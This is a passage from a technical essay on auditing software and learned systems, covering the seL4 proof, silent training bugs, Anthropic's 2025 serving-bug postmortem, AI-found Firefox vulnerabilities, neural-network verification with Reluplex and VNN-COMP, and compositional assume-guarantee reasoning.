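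The proof used three descriptions of the same kernel. The most abstract specified what each operation must do but not how. The second, derived from a prototype in the programming language Haskell, added the data structures and algorithms. The third was the C code itself. The proof showed that the second description allowed everything the C code could do, and that the abstract specification allowed everything in the second description. Together, these results establish that the C code never departs from the specification. A program called a proof assistant checked every step, so readers do not have to trust the authors' reasoning.

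The proof was about 200,000 lines long, or 23 lines for every line of C. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, and the proof took about 20. Nine of those went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse, and the team expected the proof for a similar kernel to take only about six person-years.

While proving that the C code matched the second description, the team found 160 bugs. Testing, early use and static analysis had caught only 16 of them. Most were simple slips, such as typing errors or code that a programmer had forgotten to update after the specification changed, but many could still have crashed the kernel or made it insecure.

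The team stated clearly that the proof depended on the compiler, the assembly code, the kernel's boot code and the hardware all working correctly. They also had to trust that the specification described what users wanted.

The original project verified about 435 lines of C per person-year. At that rate, Linux would need some 74,000 person-years, and even this is probably too low because parts of a large program interact. So nobody can expect a proof of this kind for a whole large system, conventional or learned, and it is practical only for small, critical parts.

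nanochat is almost exactly as long as seL4, but its length is the only thing that would make a similar proof easy. Parts of it do have clear specifications. For example, an auditor could demand a proof that its tokenizer, which cuts text into pieces and numbers them, always gives back the original text when run in reverse. But the purpose of the program is to produce a model that chats well, and nobody can write that down as a theorem. nanochat instead ends each run with a report card of scores on standard tests. As for tests of the code itself, Karpathy says that he hasn't invested much in them, though some exist, mainly for the tokenizer.

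### Mistakes that raise no error

Short code can still be hard to audit if its mistakes produce no visible failure. microgpt is a good place to see this, because a reader can work out what each mistake would do. One line in it adds up gradients:

```
child.grad += local_grad * v.grad
```

A gradient measures how much the loss, a measure of the model's error, would change if one number changed slightly. Karpathy gives the example L = a·b + a, with a = 2 and b = 3. Here a affects L through the addition, which contributes 1 to its gradient, and through the product, which contributes 3, so the gradient is 4. The code adds these contributions with `+=`. If a programmer typed `=` instead, the second contribution would overwrite the first, and the gradient would be 3. Python would raise no error and training would run to the end, but every weight that affects the loss in more than one way could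 move by the wrong amount.

Changing a slightly exposes this bug. If we raise a from 2 to 2.001, L rises from 8 to 8.004, four times the change in a, so a gradient of 3 must be wrong. In a comment below Karpathy's code, a programmer with the username chanjoongx reported a check of this kind on another version of microgpt, in which the largest disagreement was about one part in a billion. This is strong evidence that the gradients in that version are right, and nobody had to judge what makes a good invented name to get it.

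The same test would miss mistakes elsewhere in the file. microgpt shuffles its list of names, then trains on one name per step for 1,000 steps, so it sees only about 3% of the list. If someone deleted the line that shuffles, the model would train on the first 1,000 names, an unrepresentative sample that begins with Emma, Olivia, Ava and Isabella. All the gradients would still be correct, and the loss might even look better if those names resemble one another.

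A harmless setting can also become harmful when the data changes. microgpt processes at most 16 positions per name, which is enough because the longest name in the list has 15 letters. Karpathy suggests trying other lists, such as city names, and says that the rest of the code doesn't need to change. The code would run, but given "san juan capistrano", it would train on "san juan capistr" and silently ignore the last three letters and the marker for the end of the name. The line that does this is short and clear, but a reader would have to know the lengths of the new names to see the problem.

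Some sign errors are much easier to notice than others. If the line that updates the weights added the correction instead of subtracting it, the loss would normally climb, and anyone watching the training run would see it. Another line subtracts the largest score from all the scores before turning them into probabilities. Adding it instead would leave the probabilities unchanged, because it would still shift all the scores equally. The mistake would matter only if a score became so large that the computer could no longer represent the result, so an auditor could run thousands of ordinary tests without detecting it.

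The loss, the number engineers watch most closely, gives little help in finding subtler errors. In Karpathy's run, it fell from about 3.3, the value for random guessing among 27 symbols, to about 2.37. But nobody knows in advance what the right final loss is. If another run ended at 2.45, the cause could be a bug, a less suitable setting or unlucky starting weights. Alenezi notes that learned systems in use can also get worse when the world changes, even though nobody has touched the code, data or weights.

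In 2026, researchers planted flaws in machine-learning research code and found that neither expert readers nor AI models could reliably spot them.

One promising approach is to check the training process while it runs. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes TrainCheck, a tool for detecting "silent training errors". TrainCheck first infers rules that hold throughout runs of training programs known to work, such as "these two copies of the weights are always equal". It then monitors new training runs and reports any broken rules.

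One such rule, that copies of the same weight must be equal, would have immediately caught a bug in the training of BLOOM, an open language model with 176 billion weights. Large models are trained on many chips at once, and some weights are stored as identical copies on several of them. A bug in a widely used library caused some of BLOOM's copies to drift apart, but the chips kept running without an error and the loss looked normal.

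Jiang and colleagues reproduced 20 silent errors from real projects, and TrainCheck detected 18 of them within a single training step. It also found six previously unreported bugs. This is good evidence that many silent errors leave traces inside a run even when the loss looks normal. It is weaker evidence of how many errors of all kinds the tool would catch, because the researchers could only include errors that someone had already noticed and that they could reproduce. TrainCheck would probably not flag the shortened city names, since cutting long texts to a fixed length is normal in working programs.

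### Three bugs at Anthropic

Serving software can also fail silently, even at a company with plenty of tests. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced the complaints to three separate bugs that overlapped in time, none of them in the weights.

From 5 August, the system sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for an upcoming version that could take in much more text at once. At first this affected 0.8% of the model's requests, too few to stand out in average scores. On 29 August a routine change to how the system shared out work made the problem much worse, and in the worst hour 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. Users sent to a wrong server once were likely to be sent there again, so some had a bad experience for days while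 others noticed nothing.

On 25 August engineers introduced a faulty configuration on servers that use TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning. The fault occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. A user who asked a question in English might find a few Thai or Chinese characters in the answer, or an obvious syntax error in generated code. Most answers were unaffected, and a test that checks whether the final answer is right can easily miss one stray word.

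On TPUs, Anthropic used a fast approximate method to find the most probable next tokens. In December 2024 engineers noticed that the most probable token sometimes disappeared, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they rewrote the code to fix what they believed was the cause, a mismatch between two levels of numerical precision, and removed the workaround. This exposed a different bug in the compiler, which made the approximate method return completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. As with the varying answers about Richard Feynman, the outcome depended on what else the server was doing. The bug could also disappear when engineers switched on debugging tools.

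Anthropic had been running standard evaluations, safety tests and trial releases to small groups of users. It says these failed to show the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations users complained about. The three bugs produced such different symptoms on different hardware that the reports seemed to contradict one another. Anthropic's remedies included more sensitive evaluations, run continuously on the systems that serve users. For the third bug, it switched to a slower but exact method of finding the most probable tokens.

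The third case is especially awkward for the argument from short code. The faulty step has a one-line specification, to return the most probable tokens, and the final fault was not in the code that Anthropic's engineers wrote for it. A reader could have approved every line of that code and still missed the bug. Klein and colleagues had to assume a correct compiler for this reason, though later work on seL4 extended the proof to the compiled program.

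### Models that find bugs and models that write code

Auditors can now use AI models to find vulnerabilities in conventional code. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in Mozilla's Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high-severity. A month later, Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reported that a single Firefox release included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, had identified.

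Firefox's developers had reviewed and fuzzed it for many years, so these results suggest that the older methods had missed many bugs. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives another example, a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had failed to reveal despite running the faulty line five million times. Anthropic has an interest in making its models look capable, but Mozilla's figures are stronger evidence because its own engineers had to confirm and repair the bugs. Neither company can say how many vulnerabilities the models missed.

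Models are well suited to this search partly because they can check many of their own findings. To test whether a web page could make Firefox write to the wrong part of its memory, a model can build the page, open it and see whether the browser crashes. It has no equally simple way to confirm that a learning rate is badly chosen or that a data filter removes the wrong texts. The recent gains may therefore help auditors of conventional software, including the conventional parts of a learned system, more than auditors of training code.

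Short programs do have one advantage with an AI reader, because the whole text fits into a single request. Karpathy recommends doing this with nanochat, whose 333,989 characters are about 83,000 tokens. At the same ratio, the 1.6 billion bytes that one of sk's tools processed in Linux would be about 400 million tokens. A model can read a program of that size only in pieces, so it may miss a bug that depends on two distant parts.

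The way people produce conventional software has also changed. A study by He and colleagues (July 2026) found that AI models now write code faster than people review it. Many comparisons between learned and conventional systems assume that somebody has understood each line of the conventional one, and this finding weakens that assumption. A person could still read the model's code, but if nobody has, the auditor has no one to ask why a line is there.

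The clearest example so far is Bun, a program that runs JavaScript. In July 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, described an AI-assisted port of Bun, meaning a rewrite in a new form that keeps the program's behaviour. The port covered 535,496 lines in 11 days. At 200 lines an hour, one person would need about a year and a half to read it all. Sumner relied on tests to check whether the new version still worked.

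That is a reasonable approach for a port, because engineers can compare the new program with the old one and investigate any input on which they disagree. But behaviour that users depend on could change unnoticed if no test covers it. A team that asks a model to write a new training program has a harder task, because it has no earlier version to compare the results with. A mistake like the one that cuts off long city names would pass any test that checks only whether the program runs and the loss goes down.

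## Proving properties of a trained network

An auditor who has approved a learned system's code still doesn't know what its weights do. Auditors can sometimes prove that a trained network has a property for every input in a region, as we did for the toy spam filter and messages from friends. That proof took a few lines of arithmetic because the filter has only two thresholds. For larger networks, engineers use a verifier, a program that takes a network, a region of inputs and a property of the output. The verifier returns a proof or a counterexample (an input in the region that breaks the property), or it runs out of time without an answer.

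### A network with two thresholds

Take a network with one input and two thresholds:

```
y = ReLU(x) - ReLU(x - 1)
```

The claim is that y never exceeds 1 for x from 0 to 2. This is true because y rises from 0 to 1 and then stays level.

The simplest way to cover every x in that range is to use interval bounds, which track the lowest and highest values each step could produce. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 2. Since x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(x − 1) lies between 0 and 1. The bounds on y are therefore 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2, and the proof fails. This failure is not a counterexample, because no x gives y = 2. ReLU(x) reaches 2 only at x = 2, where ReLU(x − 1) is 1. The bounds are too loose because they do not account for both terms depending on the same x.

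The proof succeeds if we split the region at x = 1, where the second threshold switches on, and keep each term as an expression in x.

| Values of x | ReLU(x) | ReLU(x − 1) | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | x | 0 | x, which is at most 1 |
| 1 to 2 | x | x − 1 | x − (x − 1) = 1 |

Splitting alone would not have been enough. On the upper half, interval bounds put ReLU(x) between 1 and 2 and ReLU(x − 1) between 0 and 1, so the upper bound on y is still 2. Cutting that half into pieces of width w lowers that bound to 1 + w, which is always above 1.

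### Avoiding most of the cases

A ReLU is active when it passes its input through and inactive when it outputs zero. Once a verifier has fixed the state of every ReLU, the network reduces to a linear formula, which standard methods can check quickly. But n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states. Some combinations may be impossible. For example, n ReLUs that all act directly on a single input divide its range into at most n + 1 pieces, each with one combination. But if each ReLU has its own input running from −1 to 1, every combination occurs, so 10 ReLUs give 1,024 cases and 300 give about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

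Verifiers avoid most of these cases by alternating between two steps, bounding and branching. Bounding means quickly calculating limits on the values inside the network. These limits often determine the state of a threshold. In the example, x is never negative, so ReLU(x) is always active and the verifier needs two cases instead of four.

A better bound can make those two cases unnecessary. The output of a ReLU is never less than its input, so ReLU(x − 1) is at least x − 1, and y is at most x − (x − 1) = 1. The output is also never less than 0, but that gives only y ≤ x, which allows y = 2. More generally, α(x − 1) is a valid lower bound for any α from 0 to 1, and it gives an upper limit on y of 2 − α. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, tightens its bounds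 by gradient ascent, a method much like the one used to train networks. In this example, it would push α towards 1.

If the bounds are still too loose, the verifier branches by picking an undecided threshold and recalculating the bounds separately for its "active" and "inactive" cases. Fixing one threshold often determines the state of others in later layers. The verifier stops splitting a case once the bounds prove the property there, and continues to split the rest. Unlike proofs built from an explanation of the network, this method doesn't require understanding how the network works.

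### Collision avoidance for unmanned aircraft

The best-known early use of these ideas was on ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. It receives measurements of another aircraft, the intruder, and gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict, a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), or a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second).

Its developers had stored the advisories in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concern that it needed too much memory for certified aircraft hardware. As a possible replacement, researchers trained 45 small networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory and the time left before the aircraft lose their vertical separation. It has five inputs, 300 ReLUs in six layers, and five outputs that score the advisories, and the system selects the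 advisory with the lowest score.

Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued in *Reluplex* that simulation could not rule out faults in the networks between the tested points. They wrote ten properties and a verifier, also named Reluplex, to check them.

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 proofs |
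| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 | 23 hours |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 each | Proved for all | 8 hours and 3 hours |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advisory is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | |
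| If the vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the next is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |

Reluplex also proved the three remaining properties, each for one network, and the slowest of them took 50 hours.

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear constraints. It temporarily lets a ReLU's input and output violate the ReLU function, then repairs them, and splits the ReLU into two cases only after five repairs. Often only about 10% of the ReLUs needed splitting. On eight simpler test properties, with a limit of four hours each, the best of five general-purpose solvers solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, each within 93 seconds.

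The counterexample to the "weak left" property was an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already shown a discrepancy of this kind, and Katz and colleagues said that retraining would address it. A computer could check the same property on the original table entry by entry. The networks take up less than a five-hundredth of the table's space but were harder to check in this case, since finding this one fault took 11 hours.

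The researchers later judged the behaviour in the 35 counterexamples to the second property acceptable, which means that the property had been too strict. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so they may continue to advise a turn when the intruder is far away. None of the ten properties states that an aircraft following the advisories will avoid a collision. Katz and colleagues left that for later work.

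### Why no method is fast on every network

Katz and colleagues also proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that meets given linear conditions on its inputs and outputs. A single run of the network is enough to check a proposed counterexample, but nobody knows a fast method that finds one or rules one out in every case. Because the problem is NP-complete, such a method would also give fast methods for a large family of other problems for which no fast method is known.

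The proof turns logical puzzles into networks. In the puzzle, known as 3-SAT, each variable is either 0 or 1, and there is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". The task is to find values that make every clause true. A ReLU can evaluate one clause:

```
clause = 1 - ReLU(1 - (a + b + (1 - c)))
```

If at least one of the three parts is 1, the ReLU outputs 0 and the clause equals 1. If all three are 0, the clause equals 0. The network adds up its n clauses, and the verifier must determine whether any input gives a total of n. A verifier that did this quickly for every network would therefore solve every puzzle of this kind quickly.

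The published proof contained a mistake. A network's inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, so the construction needs an extra part to force them close to 0 or 1. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that the original condition holds for every value in that range, so it doesn't restrict the inputs. They replaced it with x − ReLU(2x − 1) = 0, which only x = 0 and x = 1 satisfy, and the result holds with this correction.

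A computer can still answer the question eventually, unlike the general questions covered by Rice's theorem. NP-completeness describes the worst case, so the time a verifier needs on real networks has to be measured.

### Network sizes and solve rates in 2026

VNN-COMP, an annual competition for network verifiers, has provided such measurements since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists eight teams and 25 sets of problems. The 2026 competition had thirteen verifiers and 30 sets. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the organisers ran all the verifiers on machines of equal cost.

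One set of 186 problems pairs the ACAS Xu networks with the ten original properties. Three verifiers solved all of them, including those that Reluplex had failed to solve, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. The leading verifiers now use GPUs, so some of the gain may come from faster hardware rather than better methods.

In the main track, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94%. Its results varied a lot between sets.

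| Task | Weights in each network | Problems | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying sentences (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 1,080 | 100% |
| Aircraft advisories (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Classifying pictures with transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 61.5% |
| Reading traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 80% |
| Sorting pictures into 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
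| Classifying large photographs (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | 18 | 100% |

The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGGNet-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its problems change only a single pixel, so most units probably stay on the same side of their thresholds. The transformers are small, and their designers simplified them to make verification easier, but they are still hard to verify because they contain more kinds of non-linear operation than a plain ReLU network. In the traffic-sign set, verifiers found counterexamples for 36 problems and proved no properties.

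These percentages depend heavily on the choice of problems. Ladner and colleagues describe a trial of α,β-CROWN on 60,000 problems for one set of image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds, in which only 5% ran out of time. The competition used 60 of those problems, deliberately including many of the slow ones, and α,β-CROWN solved 63%.

VGGNet-16, the largest network in the competition, is small by current standards. BLOOM, the language model with the silent training bug, has more than 1,200 times as many weights.

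An auditor also has to trust the verifier. Eight of the thirteen verifiers gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN had one such answer, and another verifier had 955, partly because of a late bug in the code that processes counterexamples. Vibecheck, which came second, had none, although an AI coding tool had written it over two months. These counts may be too low, because nobody knows the right answer to most problems in advance, and a false proof counts as correct unless another verifier finds a counterexample. ACT, which gave ten wrong answers on other problems, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. It received full marks, but the designers of that problem set had removed most problems with known counterexamples and warned that the set might not expose unreliable verifiers.

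Some sets address this by using problems with known answers. One turns logical puzzles into networks, much as the NP-completeness proof does, and it exposed 14 wrong answers from one verifier. In the longer term, the organisers want verifiers to write out their proofs so that a separate program can check each step, as the proof assistant did for seL4.

### The same networks as C programs

If short code with few operations makes a program checkable, verifiers for conventional software should be able to check small networks easily. *NeuroCodeBench* (Manino, Menezes and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 32 networks written in plain C, with 607 properties of the networks and the mathematical functions they use. More than half of the properties came from the 2022 network-verification competition. Six leading software verifiers each had 15 minutes per property.

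All six tools gave a high proportion of wrong answers, probably in part because they did not fully support the functions in C's standard math library, such as exponentials. About half of the missing answers were timeouts on the larger networks, which had at most 1,024 neurons.

The 2025 version of the benchmark has 912 programs, ranging from single mathematical functions to networks with 170,000 weights. The researchers knew the right answers in advance, for example because they had tried every possible 32-bit input for functions of one number. On average, the eight software verifiers gave the correct answer for 11% of the programs, a wrong answer for 3% and no answer for the rest, so about one in five of the answers they gave was wrong. The verifiers could not reliably check more than one layer of a network at a time, and giving them explicit code for the mathematical functions barely helped.

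This is poor compared with the specialised verifiers, but the two kinds of tool check different things. A network verifier usually analyses the network's formulas using exact numbers, without modelling computer memory. A software verifier has to account for how the program rounds each result, stores its numbers and calls other code. Lack of practice may also have contributed, since Manino and colleagues report that most of the software verifiers improved dramatically in the year after the first benchmark appeared.

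The results still pose a problem for the argument from short code. Every output depends on a long chain of multiplications, additions and thresholds, and the verifier has to follow the whole chain.

### When the computer rounds the numbers

A proof about a network's formulas may not hold for the program that runs, because computers round numbers. Suppose a network computes ReLU(x + 100) − ReLU(x + 99). With exact arithmetic, the output is 1 for every x from 0 to 2, so a verifier can prove that it never exceeds 1 in that range. At x = 0.6, a computer that keeps three significant digits would round 100.6 to 101 but leave 99.6 unchanged, so it would return 101 − 99.6 = 1.4.

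Real computers keep more digits, but the problem remains. Manino and colleagues give the example of SoftSign, a function sometimes used instead of the ReLU, which divides x by |x| + 1. With exact numbers, its output always rises when x rises. With 32-bit numbers, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, and an input about three millionths higher gives about 0.93749994. The drop is tiny, but a proof that relies on the output never falling no longer applies.

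Small errors can also build up over many operations. Manino and colleagues cite work showing that the accumulated errors are large enough to invalidate many of the proofs from network verifiers, and that an attacker could search for inputs where this happens. A proof for one program may not carry over to another that runs the same weights. A server may add the same numbers in a different order when it is busy, as we saw with language models. The usual file format for exchanging networks does not specify such details, so a verifier that reads the file can't take them into account.

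Verifiers introduce rounding errors of their own. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic because exact fractions would have been at least ten times slower. It checked the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and recalculated its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues said these measures increased their confidence but did not guarantee correct results.

Rounding used to let two verifiers in VNN-COMP give contradictory answers and both count as correct. One could prove a property while another refuted it with a counterexample that broke the property only within a small tolerance. Since 2026 the organisers have run each proposed counterexample in a fixed software environment, and a counterexample can overturn another verifier's proof only if it breaks the property with no tolerance. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the verdict on a borderline case still depends on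 the chosen software.

One remedy is to prove slightly more than necessary. If the output must stay below 1 and rounding can't change it by more than 0.01, a proof that the exact output stays below 0.99 is enough. But someone has to establish the 0.01 bound for the software and hardware that will run the network.

### Pedestrians and honesty

Even with faster verifiers, an auditor would still need to specify the property to prove. As with the spam filter, nobody has a formal definition of what a pedestrian-recognition network should recognise. Honesty is even harder to specify, because it would require a formal account of what the model takes to be true and what its sentences mean.

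Most proofs therefore concern small perturbations. The verifier starts from a particular picture c and considers every picture x in which no pixel differs from c by more than a small amount ε. The property is that the network gives x the same label as c. Researchers call this local robustness, and it has an exact definition:

```
if |x - c| ≤ ε for every pixel, then label(x) = label(c)
```

This property only requires the label to stay the same, even if it is wrong. If the network mistakes a pedestrian for a lamp post in one picture, a verifier could prove that it makes the same mistake on all nearby pictures. To rule this out, researchers usually start from pictures that the network already labels correctly, and a person has to supply the correct labels.

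The regions these proofs cover are also small. The transformer problems in VNN-COMP allow each colour value to change by up to 1/255 of its range. A different coat on a pedestrian would change many pixels by far more than that, so the proof would not cover the new picture. Another set of problems allows the camera to move, but the examples given are a shift of 0.01 millimetres and a rotation of 0.00025 degrees.

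Larger regions make proofs harder, and networks trained to allow proofs over larger regions tend to be less accurate. Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks that sort small pictures into ten classes. One network, trained for changes of up to 2/255, labelled 83.5% of the test pictures correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove robustness for 66.0%. Another of the same design, trained for changes of up to 8/255, labelled only 57.2% correctly, and robustness could be proved for 35.5%.

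The VNN-COMP benchmark closest to the pedestrian problem uses a simplified object detector. The property to be proved is that, under every permitted perturbation, at least one of the detector's boxes still identifies the same object with enough confidence. α,β-CROWN proved this in 66 of 72 cases. These proofs are useful evidence about resistance to small disturbances, but they do not cover a pedestrian whom the detector missed in the original picture.

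The safeNLP set comes closest to testing honesty. In part of it, a small network decides whether a person is asking a chatbot if it is human. The network's input is 30 numbers that another program computes from the question. The researchers rephrased a question in several ways and took the smallest box containing the resulting points. The verifier then had to prove that the network classifies every point in the box correctly. Across the whole set, which also includes medical questions, the leading verifiers proved the property for 418 boxes and found counterexamples for 662.

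A counterexample is a point in the box that may not correspond to any sentence. A new way of asking the question may fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply. The proof also does not cover the larger model that turns sentences into numbers. Even a perfect result would show only that the classifier recognises the question, and the chatbot could still give a false answer.

Some researchers use a second network to describe a set of inputs that they can't specify directly. For example, a generative network produces slanted versions of a handwritten digit, and the verifier proves that a classifier reads all of them correctly. This allows more realistic changes than altering pixels independently. But the proof applies only to the pictures the generative network can produce, so an auditor would also need to check that these represent slanted handwriting well.

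### Controllers with usable specifications

Defenders of formal verification can reply that many networks do have usable specifications, especially those that control machines. Their inputs are often physical quantities, such as distance, speed and angle, that engineers already have rules about. "If the intruder is directly ahead, never advise that the way is clear" is a precise statement about the inputs and outputs of ACAS Xu. It also covers a range of situations, whereas a robustness proof covers only inputs close to one image.

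VNN-COMP includes several tasks of this type. One network predicts the remaining life of an aircraft part, and the properties to prove include limits on its prediction for given sensor readings. Seven verifiers solved all 62 problems in that set. Another network proposes settings for a power grid, and the properties limit how far those settings may violate physical and safety constraints. α,β-CROWN solved 68 of the 69 problems in that set.

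Some properties cover every state that a controller might encounter within fixed limits. In cersyve, a set of 12 problems, the verifier has to determine whether all the states a network certifies as safe satisfy the safety constraints, and whether the controlled system always stays within those states once it enters them. Three verifiers solved all 12, with six proofs and six counterexamples. A proof of this kind is much stronger than a robustness result, and it doesn't depend on choosing representative examples. But the systems are small, with two to six numbers describing the state.

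Specifications for controllers can still be wrong, as the second ACAS Xu property was, but that mistake was easy to discuss because the engineers could look at the counterexamples and decide whether to change the network or the rule. Proofs about controllers also rely on a description of how the machine moves. One VNN-COMP set concerns the stability of a drone with four rotors, and α,β-CROWN solved all 80 problems, proving the property in 68 of them. To simplify the calculations, the researchers had replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small network trained to approximate them. Before relying on those proofs for a real drone, an engineer would have to find out how accurate that approximation is.

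## Breaking a system into parts and testing each

Few systems are small enough to be proved correct as a whole, and even a simple device can have too many inputs to test them all. Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, described a machine at his university that multiplied two 27-bit numbers, which allows 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, or about 18 million billion. At tens of microseconds each, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. A modern processor doing ten billion multiplications a second would finish in three weeks. But computers now commonly multiply 64-bit numbers, and at that speed the 2¹²⁸ possible pairs would take about 10²¹ years.

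The machine would perform only a tiny fraction of these multiplications in its lifetime, but nobody could know in advance which ones, so all of them had to be right. Dijkstra concluded that confidence has to come from the structure of the device. His essay *On the reliability of programs* describes studying the inside of the mechanism until you can argue that if certain cases work, all the others must work too.

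Engineers can build the multiplier mostly from about 700 one-bit adders, each of which adds three bits. An adder has only eight possible inputs, so testing every adder on every input takes about 5,600 tests. The engineers then have to prove that adders wired according to the design multiply correctly, and check that the actual wiring matches the design.

Large systems need very reliable parts. If each of N parts is correct with probability p, Dijkstra wrote, the probability P that the whole is correct is "something like" this:

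```
P = p^N
```

If a system has 1,000 parts, each independently correct with probability 0.999, the probability that all of them are correct is about 0.37. For that to reach 0.99, each part's probability of being wrong would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the parts are independent, meaning that a fault in one doesn't change the chance of a fault in another. If the only possible fault were a compiler bug that spoiled either all 1,000 parts or none, P would be 0.999. Shared faults do more harm when one part is meant to catch another's mistakes. Two detectors that each miss one pedestrian in 100 would both miss only one in 10,000 if their errors were independent. If they were trained on the same pictures, they might miss the same pedestrians, in which case the second detector would add nothing. The formula also assumes that correct parts always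 make a correct whole.

For a learned part, p instead means the share of inputs that the part handles correctly, because nobody expects a picture classifier to be right on every input. If five such parts run in a row and each is right 95% of the time, their success rates multiply to give 0.77. The success rates of the many steps in an agent's trajectory multiply in the same way.

### Where to divide a system

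*On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) compares two ways of dividing a small indexing program into modules. The program takes lines of text, produces every version of each line that can be made by moving words from the front to the end, and sorts all the versions alphabetically. For example, "trained network weights" also appears as "network weights trained" and "weights trained network".

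Most programmers would make a separate module for each processing step, such as input, shifting, sorting and output. These modules would share tables in memory, so they would all depend on the tables' layout. Parnas instead designed each module to hide a design decision from the others. His line-storage module returns any character another module requests, and no other module depends on how it stores the text. He then considered five likely changes to the program.

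| Change | Modules affected, if divided by processing step | Modules affected, if divided by hidden decision |
|---|---|---|
| Use a new input format | 1 | 1 |
| Stop keeping all the lines in memory | Every module | 1 |
| Pack the characters differently | Every module | 1 |
| Store the shifted lines themselves, not an index to them | 3 | 1 |
| Sort gradually instead of all at once | At least 2 | 1 |

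The same property saves an auditor work, because if a change stays inside one module and that module still does what the others rely on, the auditor has to re-examine only that module. Parnas pointed out that both versions of the program could be identical once assembled into machine code, because the division into modules exists in the text that people read and change. A trained network has no such text, so any parts inside it have to be discovered after training.

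Parts are rarely completely separate. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its parts are much stronger than those between them. His example was a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. Temperatures even out quickly within a room but slowly between rooms. An engineer can study one room alone over a short period, but over a longer one also needs the average temperature of each of the other rooms, though not of their individual cubicles.

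Learned parts often depend closely on the parts that feed them. Suppose the toy spam filter's link counter wrongly counted embedded pictures as links during training. A stranger's advertisement with one link and one picture reached the network as L = 2, scored 0.14 and went to spam. An engineer later corrects the counter. The same advertisement now gives L = 1 and a score of −0.64, so the filter delivers it. Correcting the counter has made the system worse because the network's weights are still fitted to the old counts. Sculley, Holt and colleagues summed up this problem in their paper on technical debt as "changing anything changes everything".

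### A contract between an estimator and a controller

Engineers use contracts to specify how parts depend on each other. A contract states what a part may assume about its inputs and what it must then guarantee about its outputs. For example, suppose a vehicle has to stay within 2 metres of the centre of its lane. A network turns each camera picture into an estimate e of the vehicle's true offset d from the centre. A controller then moves the vehicle back by half the estimate, so the next offset is d − e/2. The argument that the vehicle stays in its lane has four steps.

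1. State an assumption about the network: whenever the vehicle is within 2 metres of the centre, the estimate is within 1 metre of the truth.
2. Prove that the controller works under this assumption. The next offset equals d/2 − (e − d)/2. The first term is at most 1 metre and the second at most 0.5, so the next offset is at most 1.5 metres.
3. Show that the network meets the assumption for every picture the camera could take within the lane.
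4. Combine the results. If the vehicle starts within 2 metres, the estimate is good enough, so the next offset is within 2 metres, so the next estimate is good enough, and so on.

This is assume-guarantee reasoning. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) write the simplest form of the rule with triples, where ⟨A, M, P⟩ means that any system that contains M and satisfies the assumption A also has the property P.

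```
<A, M1, P>            controller and vehicle have property P, if A holds
<true, M2, A>         camera and network always satisfy A
-------------------
<true, M1 || M2, P>   the combined system always has property P
```

*Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) proposed this approach for systems that contain neural networks, and identified choosing suitable assumptions as the main challenge. Păsăreanu and colleagues compute the assumption automatically. They first give the controller perfect estimates, which exposes any errors in the controller itself. They then work backwards from every forbidden state and exclude the sequences of estimates that could lead there. The result is the weakest assumption that still guarantees safety, so no network is rejected unnecessarily. In the lane example, the weakest fixed limit on the error is 2 metres,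 because the two terms in step 2 could then each reach 1 metre.

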